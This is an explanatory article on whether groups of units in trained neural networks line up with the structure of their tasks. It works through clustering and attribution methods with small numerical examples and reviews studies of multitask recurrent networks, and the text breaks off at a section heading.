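# Do Groups of Units in Neural Networks Match the Structure of the Task?

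## What would it mean for groups of units to match a task?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs are close to the desired ones. Any organisation in the trained network comes from this process, since nobody specifies what each calculation is for. Researchers can then group parts of the network that respond alike, connect mostly to each other, or affect the same outputs, and ask whether these groups correspond to anything in the task. A network that has learned many tasks might contain a group for each one, and a network that recognises digits might contain a group for sevens. It is also possible that the groups match no division of the task that a person would make.

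Much depends on what "correspond" means, and researchers use the word for quite different findings.

### Units, layers and three kinds of network

The smallest part is a unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. The result is the unit's activation, a single number at any one time:

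a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training changes the weights w and the constant b, but not the function f, which the designer chooses. A common choice for f turns every negative sum into zero. A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs, so a layer of 100 units produces a list of 100 activations.

In a recurrent network, a layer also receives its own activations from the previous time step. If h(t) is the list of activations at time t and x(t) is the input, then h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b), where W and U are tables of weights. This loop lets the network retain information about a stimulus after it has gone. Researchers often train such networks on tasks from laboratory experiments with animals. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, used 11 such tasks. In one, the correct response points away from a single stimulus; in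 another, it indicates which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. Since the same stimulus can require different responses in different tasks, the network needs an extra signal, called the rule input, to specify the current task. Typically each task has its own rule input unit, which is on during that task and off otherwise. All the tasks share the same recurrent units and recurrent weights, so any division of labour among those units has to come from training.

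In a feed-forward network, activations pass once from input to output, without loops. The standard small example classifies MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network takes in the 784 pixel values and transforms them through one or more hidden layers, and the most active of its ten output units gives the answer. It has only one task, so it has no rule input, and the divisions that groups of units might match are the ten digits. Anthropic researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread found that even an MNIST network with only one hidden layer is poorly understood, with hidden units that "appear inscrutable".

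The transformer is the design behind current language models, which predict the next piece of a text. It works on tokens, chunks of text that may be words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes how the model maps each token to an embedding, a list of hundreds to thousands of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (also MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it:

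h′ = h + attention(h and the lists at earlier positions)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream. Later papers credit this way of looking at transformers to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last block, one more table of weights converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but that studies of language models mostly use it for the units inside the feed-forward network. There, one table of weights expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, the activation function acts on each number separately, and another table compresses the result. The neurons are the elements of the longer list. The coordinates of the residual stream should in theory have no special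 significance, because any rotated set of axes would work as well. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that in practice they do, and tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm. A study that groups residual stream coordinates is therefore not measuring quite the same thing as a study that groups neurons.

### Partitions, modules and task structure

A partition assigns every unit to exactly one group, and each group is a module. For example, {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6} is a partition of six units. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) call this "all-or-nothing" membership and contrast it with principal component analysis, a common way of summarising activity, in which every unit contributes something to every component.

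A module in this sense need not have a function. Ten units allow 115,975 different partitions, nearly all of them useless, so whether the modules are useful depends on the criterion for choosing a partition. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, treat a module as a cluster of units that function similarly to each other and differently from the rest, and pick the partition with the highest score on a measure called modularity, or Q. They acknowledge that this definition is meant to make experiments possible and does not settle what a module is.

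Groups can also be defined by how units are connected. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, where connections are denser within groups than between them, from functional modularity, where parts have independent and specialised functions. Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network's weights into clusters lowers accuracy and does not give the clusters meaningful roles.

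Some studies describe modules without partitioning the network. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) select the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks and measure how much the selections overlap. These selections can share neurons, and they leave out most of the network, so low overlap between them does not divide the whole model into parts.

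The groups are compared with task structure, meaning the divisions within what a network does or receives. These may be tasks, steps that several tasks share, classes of input, or the subjects of sentences. Suppose a network has four tasks: respond towards a stimulus at once, towards it after a delay, away from it at once, and away from it after a delay. Its work can also be divided into steps shared between tasks, since both delayed tasks need memory and both "away" tasks need a reversal. A group of units for memory would match the steps very well but the tasks rather badly. Anyone who claims a match therefore has to say which division the groups match, preferably before looking at the groups, because with enough candidate divisions, one of them will fit.

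### One fixed partition, or a new one for each input

Suppose a researcher records a recurrent network on all its tasks and uses all the recordings to compute a single partition of its units into modules. The units in one module vary mostly during decision tasks, and the units in another mostly during memory tasks. Task variance measures this as how much a unit's activity changes across the conditions of a task. The network then has something like a division of labour. Each unit stays in the same module across tasks, so the finding is about what each module does.

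In a different kind of analysis, Tanner and colleagues trained one recurrent network on two tasks: deciding which of two noisy stimuli has the higher average, and reporting after a delay whether a "go" or a "no-go" signal had come. For every trial, they computed a new partition from the way the units' activity rose and fell together. Partitions from two trials of the same task were more alike than partitions from different tasks. They did the same with an MNIST classifier, computing one partition for each batch of 100 images of the same digit, and with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, computing one for each of nine sentences about cars, houses or cats. In all three networks, the same unit can belong to different modules on different occasions, and these changes in membership reveal the task, digit or subject.

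An example with four units shows that either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that during task A, units 1 and 2 rise and fall together, as do units 3 and 4, while during task B, unit 1 moves with 3 and unit 2 with 4. The partition always identifies the task, yet all four units are active in both tasks and no module belongs to either. Now suppose instead that only units 1 and 2 contribute to task A, only units 3 and 4 contribute to task B, and the idle pair keeps fluctuating slightly in step. The partition is {1,2}, {3,4} in both tasks, so recomputing it reveals nothing about the task, even though each pair is fully specialised.

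So a recomputed partition that identifies the task is not evidence that the network has a module for that task. Tanner and colleagues interpret their two-task result in roughly this way. They take it to suggest that the group a unit belongs to changes with context, and they connect it to "mixed selectivity", the finding in neuroscience that single cells take part in several functions.

### Three strengths of evidence

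The weakest kind of evidence is that one can guess the task, digit or subject better than chance from how the units are partitioned into groups. Inputs differ between tasks and between digits; a handwritten 1, for example, fills different pixels from a handwritten 0. Even a network with random weights may pass some of these differences on to its activity, and so to its partitions. To rule that out, researchers need to run the same analysis on an untrained network as a control.

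It is harder for groups to line up with the parts of the task, because their boundaries have to fall in the right places. Han and colleagues fixed four domains in advance from research on the human brain: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. When they clustered their 46 tasks by shared neurons, the clusters largely reproduced those domains, which would be hard to get by accident. Alignment can still mislead, especially when it rests only on which units respond to what. A unit may vary with a task without contributing to the answer, so Saha and colleagues treat response preference as a proxy for modularity. In one of their networks, about 30% of the units counted as specialised for one of two tasks, but when they removed units according to preference, the collateral damage outweighed any selective effect.

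The strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means removing or replacing the activity or connections of chosen units and measuring what the network can no longer do. If the groups match the task, removing one should harm its own part of the task and spare the others. This has to hold in both directions, because if removing module 1 ruins task A and leaves task B intact, task A may just be more fragile and suffer from damage anywhere. If removing module 2 then ruins B and leaves A intact, that explanation fails. Neuroscientists call this two-way pattern a double dissociation, and Saha and colleagues describe it as their field's "gold standard" for modularity. Han and colleagues also used ablation. They had selected neurons by estimating each one's effect on the answer, which goes further than response preference, but the estimate is a linear approximation, so they replaced the neurons'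 activations and measured the drop in accuracy directly.

Tanner and colleagues give a small, clear example from a recurrent network with a single task, deciding which of two stimuli has the higher average. They found four modules. The activity of one was positively correlated with the accumulated evidence for stimulus 1 (0.78), and the activity of another was negatively correlated with it (−0.86). When they cut the connections from module 1 to the output units, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on trials where stimulus 1 was the right answer and did not change on the other trials. Cutting module 2's connections to the output had the reverse effect. This double dissociation is clean but fairly narrow, because the cuts removed only connections to the output and the recurrent units went on computing as before. The experiment shows which units the output relies on for each answer, but not whether either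 module could function without the other.

What counts as success also depends on which division is being tested. In the four-task network above, removing a memory module should harm both delayed tasks. An ablation that fails to separate the tasks does not prove that they are tangled, since they may occupy separate subspaces, which are sets of directions of activity that each involve many units.

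### Why separate parts would be useful

If a network split into parts with separate jobs, one could study, repair or reuse a part without tracing its links to everything else. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the classic account of why this works, calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Simon concludes that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the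 long run. Once the cubicles have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

Tanner and colleagues in effect ran the one-thermometer test on recurrent networks by replacing each unit's activity with the average of its module and comparing the result with the original. The correlation was 0.71 for the decision task and 0.69 for the go/no-go task, which is decent for a description that uses only a few numbers, though it loses a good deal. Their modules are also defined differently from Simon's rooms, because they group units by how strongly they vary together, while Simon grouped parts by how strongly they *act on* each other. Parts can vary together without interacting, as when two rooms have heaters on the same timer but exchange no heat.

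It is also not obvious that trained networks should be nearly decomposable. Simon thought that complex systems in nature tend to be nearly decomposable because evolution assembles them faster from stable smaller pieces. Standard training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so his argument does not automatically apply. Full separation may not even be desirable. Lange and colleagues point out that knowing what an object is helps to locate it, and knowing where it is helps to identify it, so useful parts will often have to share information.

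Simon left open whether people can understand the world because it has a hierarchy of parts, or whether it only appears to have one because they don't notice whatever isn't hierarchical. This difficulty is a practical one with neural networks, because an algorithm that searches for the best partition will return one for any network, even one with no meaningful parts.

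## How are groups of units found and compared with the task?

Grouping units by response, by wiring or by effect on the output can produce quite different groups from the same network, even though a unit's connections determine both what it responds to and what it can affect.

In a small example, a researcher records the activity of six units while a network processes its inputs, then computes the correlation between each pair. Correlation is +1 when two units rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Units 1, 2 and 3 correlate at 0.8 with each other, as do units 4, 5 and 6. Every other pair correlates at 0.1. The two groups are obvious here, but a real layer has hundreds of units in no particular order, and their correlations take many values in between.

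### Correlated activity and modularity

Modularity maximization treats the correlation matrix as a network in which the correlation between two units is the strength of their link. Each partition gets a score:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m) δ(g_i, g_j)

The sum runs over all pairs i, j. A_ij is the correlation between units i and j, with zeros on the diagonal because a unit's correlation with itself is uninformative. Unit i's correlations sum to k_i, and the k's of all units sum to 2m. Unit i belongs to group g_i, and δ is 1 if both units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term k_i k_j / 2m is the correlation expected between i and j by chance, if every unit kept its total but spread it over the others at random.

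In the example, every unit has two links of 0.8 and three of 0.1:

k_i = 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.9
2m = 6 × 1.9 = 11.4
k_i k_j / 2m = 1.9 × 1.9 / 11.4 = 0.3167

For the partition {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, each group contains six ordered pairs of different units, so the correlations inside groups add up to 12 × 0.8 = 9.6. The chance term also applies to each unit paired with itself, so each group has nine chance terms, and together they add up to 18 × 0.3167 = 5.7.

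Q = (9.6 − 5.7) / 11.4 ≈ 0.342

Moving unit 3 to the wrong group gives {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. The small group contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The large group contributes 4.8 from units 4, 5 and 6, plus 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 from unit 3's weak links to them. The total is 7.0, compared with a chance value of (4 + 16) × 0.3167 = 6.333.

Q = (7.0 − 6.333) / 11.4 ≈ 0.058

Without the chance term, putting all the units in one group would always give the highest score. The term reduces that score to exactly 0, and six groups of one unit each score −0.167.

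Six units have only 203 partitions, so a computer can try them all. A real layer has far too many, so researchers use a shortcut such as the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every unit in its own group, then takes the units one at a time and moves each to whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. If unit 1 joins unit 2, Q rises by 2 × (0.8 − 0.3167) / 11.4 ≈ 0.085, while joining unit 4 would lower it by 0.038. When no single move raises Q, the algorithm treats each group as one large unit and repeats the process. In the example, merging {1,2,3} with {4,5,6} would lower Q from 0.342 to 0, so the algorithm stops.

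Researchers don't have to choose the number of groups in advance, which is an advantage. Lange and colleagues, who used a different search for the highest Q, rarely found more than six groups in a layer of 64 units. However, Louvain visits the units in random order, so its partitions can differ slightly from run to run. For this reason, Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, ran it 1,000 times on each network they examined. Anyone who compares the partitions from two trials should therefore check how much two runs on the *same* trial differ.

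### What to do with negative correlations

If unit 3 instead fell whenever it used to rise, its correlations with units 1 and 2 would become −0.8, and those with units 4, 5 and 6 would become −0.1. Unit 1's total would then be 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.3, as if it had hardly any links, although it has two very strong ones. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021) warns about this cancelling. *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data* (2008) traces the problem to the chance term, which treats each unit's share of the total as a probability. Negative links make that interpretation invalid. Both papers remedy this by separating the positive links from the negative ones and giving each set its own chance model.

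That leaves the question of how to combine the two scores. Call the score for positive links Q⁺, and let Q⁻ be high when groups contain few negative links. Simply adding them works badly, because one negative correlation between two groups would contribute 0.5, more than the whole score of the original example. Rubinov and Sporns give the negative part less weight:

Q* = Q⁺ + [v⁻ / (v⁺ + v⁻)] Q⁻

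Here v⁺ and v⁻ are the total sizes of the positive and negative links. They reason that a positive correlation shows directly which units belong together, while a negative one only shows which group a unit does not belong to. According to *SignedLouvain* (2024), the Louvain algorithm can maximise signed scores as well as ordinary ones. However, *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) points out that the chance model's assumptions do not hold for correlation matrices.

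With unit 3 inverted, v⁺ is 7.6 and v⁻ is 3.8. Unit 3 now has no positive links, so Q⁺ is 0.253 whether it stays with units 1 and 2 or is in a group of its own. The negative part adds 0.004 if it stays and 0.145 if it leaves. Q* is therefore 0.258 for {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and 0.398 for {1,2}, {3}, {4,5,6}, so the search will separate unit 3 from units 1 and 2.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the network. If unit 3 feeds into the next layer through a negative weight, it does the same job as unit 1, and separating them hides this. Lange and colleagues avoid the problem by using the absolute value of the covariance (correlation before rescaling), which puts units of opposite sign together. But sometimes the sign matters. Tanner and colleagues used a signed version of Q to find the two opposed modules in the decision network described earlier. Absolute values would have tended to merge them.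 The pattern also held on average across 100 more networks, where the modules' mean correlations with the evidence were 0.73 and −0.74.

Rubinov and Sporns developed their score for brain imaging and give neurobiological reasons for the lower weight. These reasons do not obviously apply to artificial networks, where training can flip a unit's sign and compensate by flipping the signs of its outgoing weights.

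Two other weaknesses are unrelated to sign. A unit that works with both groups is assigned to only one. Q also doesn't depend on whether the network uses a unit's activity. If every outgoing weight of unit 2 were zero, unit 2 would still respond to its inputs and correlate at 0.8 with units 1 and 3, so Q would not change.

### Task variance

Nothing in a correlation matrix identifies the tasks. For recurrent networks that perform many tasks, there is a method that brings them in from the start, by measuring how much each unit varies in each task. The researcher switches off the random noise in the network, presents the whole range of stimuli for task A, and records unit i at every time step. If r_i(j,t) is its activity at time t on trial j, and r̄_i(t) is the average over all trials at that time, then the task variance is

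TV_i(A) = average over j and t of (r_i(j,t) − r̄_i(t))²

A unit that responds the same way to every stimulus has a task variance of zero. Repeating the calculation for every task gives each unit a profile with one number per task. Researchers usually divide each profile by its largest entry so that very active units don't dominate.

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the units by their profiles. It places k centres among the profiles, assigns each unit to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its units' profiles. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

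Suppose the network in the example has two tasks. Units 1 and 2 have task variances of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B, and units 4, 5 and 6 have the reverse. Unit 3 has a variance of 0.5 in both tasks. It can still have a correlation of 0.8 with units 1 and 2, because correlation depends on whether the units' activations vary together, not on how much each one varies in each task. Dividing each unit's variances by the larger of the two gives the profiles (1, 0.11) for units 1 and 2, (1, 1) for unit 3, and (0.11, 1) for units 4, 5 and 6.

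With k = 2, the best solution is {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}. Unit 3 is equally far from units 1 and 2 and from units 4, 5 and 6, at a distance of 0.89. It joins units 1 and 2 only because that group is smaller, so its centre moves more easily. With k = 3, unit 3 gets its own group. Researchers often choose k using the silhouette score, which compares a unit's average distance to the rest of its group, d_own, with its average distance to the nearest other group, d_other. The score is 1 − d_own/d_other when d_own is the smaller distance, and 0 by convention for a unit alone in its group. The average score is about 0.72 for two groups and 0.83 for three, so this method puts unit 3, which serves both tasks, in a separate group, whereas modularity put it with units 1 and 2.

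For a closer look at two tasks, there is the fractional task variance:

FTV = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B)

Units 1 and 2 have an FTV of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Units 4, 5 and 6 have −0.8, and unit 3 has 0. A histogram of FTV over a whole layer shows whether the units form two separate groups or mostly have values near 0.

Flipping the sign of a unit's activity doesn't change its variance, so opposite signs don't matter here. But an FTV of 0 is ambiguous, because unit 3 might carry out one step that both tasks share or do two unrelated things. A worse problem is that the analysis drops any unit that is on throughout task A and off throughout task B. Such a unit would indicate the task perfectly, but its activity doesn't vary *within* either task, so its task variance is zero. Variance also measures a unit's response, so this method would again fail to detect that unit 2 has no effect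 when its outgoing weights are zero.

The method is also somewhat circular. Because the profiles consist of tasks, any resulting group can be described in terms of tasks, so the description alone is not evidence of a match. The relevant evidence is how clearly the groups separate. Correlation-based modules have an advantage here because they are formed without task labels.

### Connection weights as a graph

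It is also possible to look for groups without showing the network any inputs. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn the network into a graph. Each unit is a point, and two units in adjacent layers have a link whose strength A_ij is the absolute value of the weight between them. A unit's degree is the sum of its links, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. A good partition has little weight crossing between groups relative to their volumes. The normalized cut measures this:

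n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links from group X_i to everything outside it. Unlike Q, a *low* n-cut is good.

Suppose the 0.8s and 0.1s in the example are the sizes of recurrent weights between the six units, the same in both directions. Splitting the units into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} cuts nine links of 0.1, for a total of 0.9, and each group has a volume of 3 × 1.9 = 5.7. The n-cut is 0.9/5.7 + 0.9/5.7 ≈ 0.316. Splitting them into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6} cuts links that add up to 2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.2, and the volumes are 3.8 and 7.6. The n-cut is then 2.2/3.8 + 2.2/7.6 ≈ 0.868, which is much worse.

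Finding the lowest n-cut is again too hard to do exactly. Spectral clustering approximates it in three steps:

1. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find its k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector assigns one number to each unit, and strongly linked units tend to get similar numbers in these eigenvectors.
3. Use the k numbers for each unit as its coordinates, and run k-means on them.

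With k = 2 in the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for all six units, so it can't separate them. The second is +1 for units 1, 2 and 3 and −1 for units 4, 5 and 6, so k-means easily splits the units into those two groups.

Filan and colleagues set k to 12, which makes 12 the worst possible n-cut. Their networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. Since uneven weights can produce clusters by accident, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the trained network with the shuffled ones. Some networks trained with a penalty on large weights had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups had become almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks because they judged that such a score did not reflect most of the network.

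Because the graph uses absolute weights, units 1 and 3 can be in the same group even if one excites what the other suppresses. A unit shared by two groups still has to be assigned to one of them. The larger limitation is that the graph doesn't include activity, so a strong connection counts fully even if the unit at its start never switches on for any real input. The size of a weight isn't always meaningful either. If a unit's activation function sets negative sums to zero, multiplying its incoming weights and its constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph, and possibly the groups, without changing what the network computes.

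### Effect on the output

The most direct way to learn a unit's function is to interfere with it and observe the output. In a network with six units, researchers can ablate each one in turn. Han and colleagues had to test well over a million neurons per language model on 46 tasks, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once.

Each test item is a pair of inputs that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The model processes both, and each neuron gets a score:

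attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer over the other one changes as the neuron's activation changes. Both the gradient and the difference in activation are necessary. Many neurons respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting the verb, so they have a large difference but a gradient near zero. A neuron with a large gradient but the same activation on both inputs cannot distinguish them.

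Here is the calculation for task A in the six-unit network, with unit 3 upside down and no outgoing connections from unit 2:

| Unit | Activation difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Unit 2 has the strongest response but a score of zero. Unit 3 gets a high score despite its reversed sign, because the two minus signs cancel. Attribution therefore handles two of the cases where signed correlation failed.

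The next step is to compare tasks. Han and colleagues add up the scores over all items in a task and keep the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. For two tasks with top sets S_A and S_B, they compute the Jaccard overlap:

J = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

In the example, the top two units for task A are 1 and 3. If the top two for task B are 3 and 4, the tasks share one of three units, so J = 1/3. Unit 3 counts towards both tasks, which a partition would not allow. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the same pool, would have a Jaccard value of about 0.05%, so a small value can still be far above chance.

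For the ablations that check these estimates, Han and colleagues take the top neurons for one task, run the model on another task, and replace those neurons' activations with the values they have on the *other* task's alternative input. They prefer this to setting activations to zero, because zero may be a value that the neuron never normally takes, and the damage could then have little to do with the neuron's function. (Their results were similar when they did use zeros.)

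These methods can also miss units that matter. If the output needs only one of units 1 and 3, removing either alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Keeping only positive scores leaves out neurons that work against the right answer. Han and colleagues also compute their scores only at the last token before the answer, so they can miss a neuron that contributes earlier in the sentence.

### Comparing one grouping with another

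Group numbers are arbitrary, so one cannot compare two partitions by checking whether unit 5 is in "group 2" both times. The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of units instead. Let n_ij be the number of units that are in group i of the first partition and group j of the second, let a_i and b_j be the sizes of those groups, and write C(x,2) = x(x−1)/2 for the number of pairs among x units. Then

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

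S = Σ C(n_ij,2)
E = Σ C(a_i,2) × Σ C(b_j,2) / C(n,2)
M = ½ [Σ C(a_i,2) + Σ C(b_j,2)]

S is the number of pairs that both partitions keep together, E is the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and M is the average number of pairs that each partition keeps together.

Six units form 15 pairs. Dividing the units into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} puts six of those pairs in the same group, and dividing them into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6} puts seven in the same group. Four pairs are in the same group both times: 1 with 2, and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6.

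E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8
M = (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5
ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 1.2 / 3.7 ≈ 0.324

The two partitions agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67% (four pairs are together in both, and six are apart in both). Random groups of the same sizes would produce a good part of that agreement, so the correction for chance makes a big difference.

Comparing groups with the task requires one of the two partitions to come from the task. One could label each unit by the task in which it varies most. In the example, this gives {1,2} for task A, {4,5,6} for task B, and {3} for both. The ARI between this partition and the correlation-based one is (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6) ≈ 0.71. Tanner and colleagues instead compute the ARI between partitions from different batches of digit images. Han and colleagues use it to compare their clusters of tasks, rather than units, with the four predefined domains. The ARI therefore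 measures something different in each of these three cases, and a high value in one implies little about the others.

### Do the methods find the same groups?

Lange and colleagues tested this on 249 small MNIST classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They kept the search for the highest Q the same and changed only the definition of similarity. Some definitions were "upstream", meaning that they depended on how units respond: the absolute covariance of two units' activity, or how similarly they react to small changes in the pixels. Others were "downstream" and depended on what the units affect. One of these compares how changes in each unit would shift the ten outputs:

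S_ij = (1/K) |Σ (∂y/∂h_i) · (∂y/∂h_j)|

Here the sum is over K images, h_i is the activation of unit i, and y is the list of outputs. Another measured whether one unit's effect on the network's error depends on the other unit's activation.

The upstream definitions agreed with each other, and so did the downstream ones, but there was little agreement between the two families, although the researchers had predicted that all the definitions would broadly agree. The gap between the families was also present in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. So in these networks, which units respond alike was a poor guide to which units affect the output alike.

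In Tanner's recurrent networks, units with similar activity seem more likely to have similar effects. Tanner and colleagues disconnected one unit at a time, started the network from 625 different states, and measured how far each state ended up from its usual place one time step later. Two units had similar effects if removing them disturbed the same states. Similarity of effect correlated with similarity of activity at 0.59 in a network trained on the go/no-go task, but only at 0.26 in one trained on the decision task.

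In the same study, recurrent units with similar weights from the input tended to have similar activity, with a correlation of 0.51 in a decision network. When the researchers grouped units by their input weights and scored that partition on the activity correlations, Q was 0.33, well above the scores of 1,000 random reshufflings. The weights between recurrent units were poor predictors of which units would have similar activity. The Jacobian was a better predictor. It is a table of how much each unit's next activation would change if another unit's current activation changed slightly, and it depends on the state of the network as well as on the weights. The similarity of its rows had an average correlation of 0.40 with the activity correlations in decision networks and 0.27 in go/no-go networks.

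The two studies measure different effects, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Lange and colleagues measured how a unit affects the final answer or the error, while Tanner and colleagues measured how it affects the recurrent layer one step later. A unit can strongly affect the next state of its own layer while barely affecting the answer.

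## Do recurrent networks trained on many tasks form a group for each task?

Recurrent networks trained on many tasks often form groups of units, but these groups usually correspond to operations that several tasks share, such as reversing or remembering a direction, and only sometimes to a single task.

In the classic experiment, from 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues at New York University trained networks on 20 tasks and devised task variance to analyse them. Yang explains in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* that they wanted to know why the brain has several areas, and started from the intuition that doing many tasks requires specialisation. Animal experiments could not settle the question because most had involved one task at a time.

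### Twenty tasks in one network

The main network had 256 recurrent units. It received a fixation signal, 20 rule inputs (one for each task) and two rings of 32 stimulus inputs. Each ring represented a position on a circle for one kind of stimulus, or modality, such as direction of motion or colour. The output was another ring of 32 units for the direction of the response, plus a unit that had to stay on until it was time to respond. A trial counted as correct if the network did not respond early and its response was within 36° of the target.

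The activation function was softplus, f(x) = log(1 + eˣ). It is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large, so activations are never negative and have no upper limit.

| Family | Tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | Respond towards a stimulus: on a signal, at once, or from memory |
| Anti | 3 | The same, but in the opposite direction |
| Decision | 5 | Respond towards the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli |
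| Delayed decision | 5 | The same, but the stimuli come one after the other |
| Matching | 4 | Respond only if two successive stimuli match, or only if they don't |

Two of the five decision tasks present stimuli in a single modality, and a third presents stimuli in two modalities that the network has to combine. The other two also present both modalities, but the network has to ignore modality 2 in context task 1 and modality 1 in context task 2.

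Training mixed all the tasks at random, but the two context tasks came up five times as often as the others. Otherwise, the network tended to add up both modalities regardless of the rule, which is enough to get about 75% of the context-task trials right.

### Clusters for shared operations

Yang and colleagues described each unit by its 20 task variances and grouped the units with k-means, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 30. The silhouette score was highest at a dozen or so clusters (about 15 according to the published text, 12 in the plot). Units in the same cluster varied in roughly the same subset of tasks, and a single task could involve several clusters.

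They then ablated the clusters one at a time, by cutting all of a cluster's outgoing connections, and retested the network on all 20 tasks. Removing one cluster harmed performance on the whole family of Anti tasks. Removing a second harmed decisions that use modality 1, and removing a third harmed those that use modality 2. Another cluster contributed to both simultaneous and delayed decisions, although only the delayed ones require the network to remember the first stimulus. When the researchers measured variance separately for each stage of a trial, they also found a cluster whose activity varied strongly while the network was responding but not while it was viewing the stimulus. This cluster presumably helps produce responses in all the tasks.

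The ablations don't fit Han and colleagues' description of the experiment as a case of units "each engaged only during one particular task". If every task had its own group, removing the group for Anti should leave delayed Anti intact. Yang and colleagues conclude that the units serve processes shared across tasks rather than individual tasks.

They found more evidence of sharing when they changed the rule inputs. Instead of switching on a single rule input, the researchers switched on Anti and delayed Go and set Go to −1, which amounts to

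Anti + (delayed Go − Go)

If the difference between delayed Go and Go is an instruction to remember, adding that difference to Anti should produce delayed Anti. The network performed delayed Anti well with this input but failed with several other combinations. A similar sum worked for one of the delayed context tasks, but not for the matching tasks. So the network had learned some, but not all, of the relations between tasks.

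### Five relationships between pairs of tasks

Twenty tasks form 190 pairs. For each pair, Yang and colleagues plotted the fractional task variance (FTV) of every unit that was active in at least one of the two tasks. They informally sorted the resulting histograms into five types:

| Type | Example | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Anti and the decision on modality 1 | Peaks near −1 and +1, with few units between |
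| Inclusive | Delayed and simultaneous decisions on modality 1 | Skewed to one side: no unit varies only in the simultaneous task |
| Mixed | The decision on modality 1 and context task 1 | One broad hump around 0 |
| Disjoint-equal | Context tasks 1 and 2 | Peaks at both ends and another at 0 |
| Disjoint-mixed | Matching and non-matching by category | Many units near the ends, the rest spread between them |

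Only the disjoint type looks like a separate group for each task, but a unit that varies in Anti and not in the decision task may vary just as much in the other two Anti tasks. The inclusive type makes sense if the delayed decision task uses everything that the simultaneous one does and also needs memory.

The histograms were similar across 20 networks that started from different random weights. As a control, the researchers rotated the network's activity at random, so that each new "unit" was a blend of all the old ones. A rotation preserves the distances between patterns of activity, so an analysis of the whole population would give the same result as before. But the FTV histograms changed clearly, which means that the clusters depend on how the network uses its individual units.

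### How one network makes context-dependent decisions

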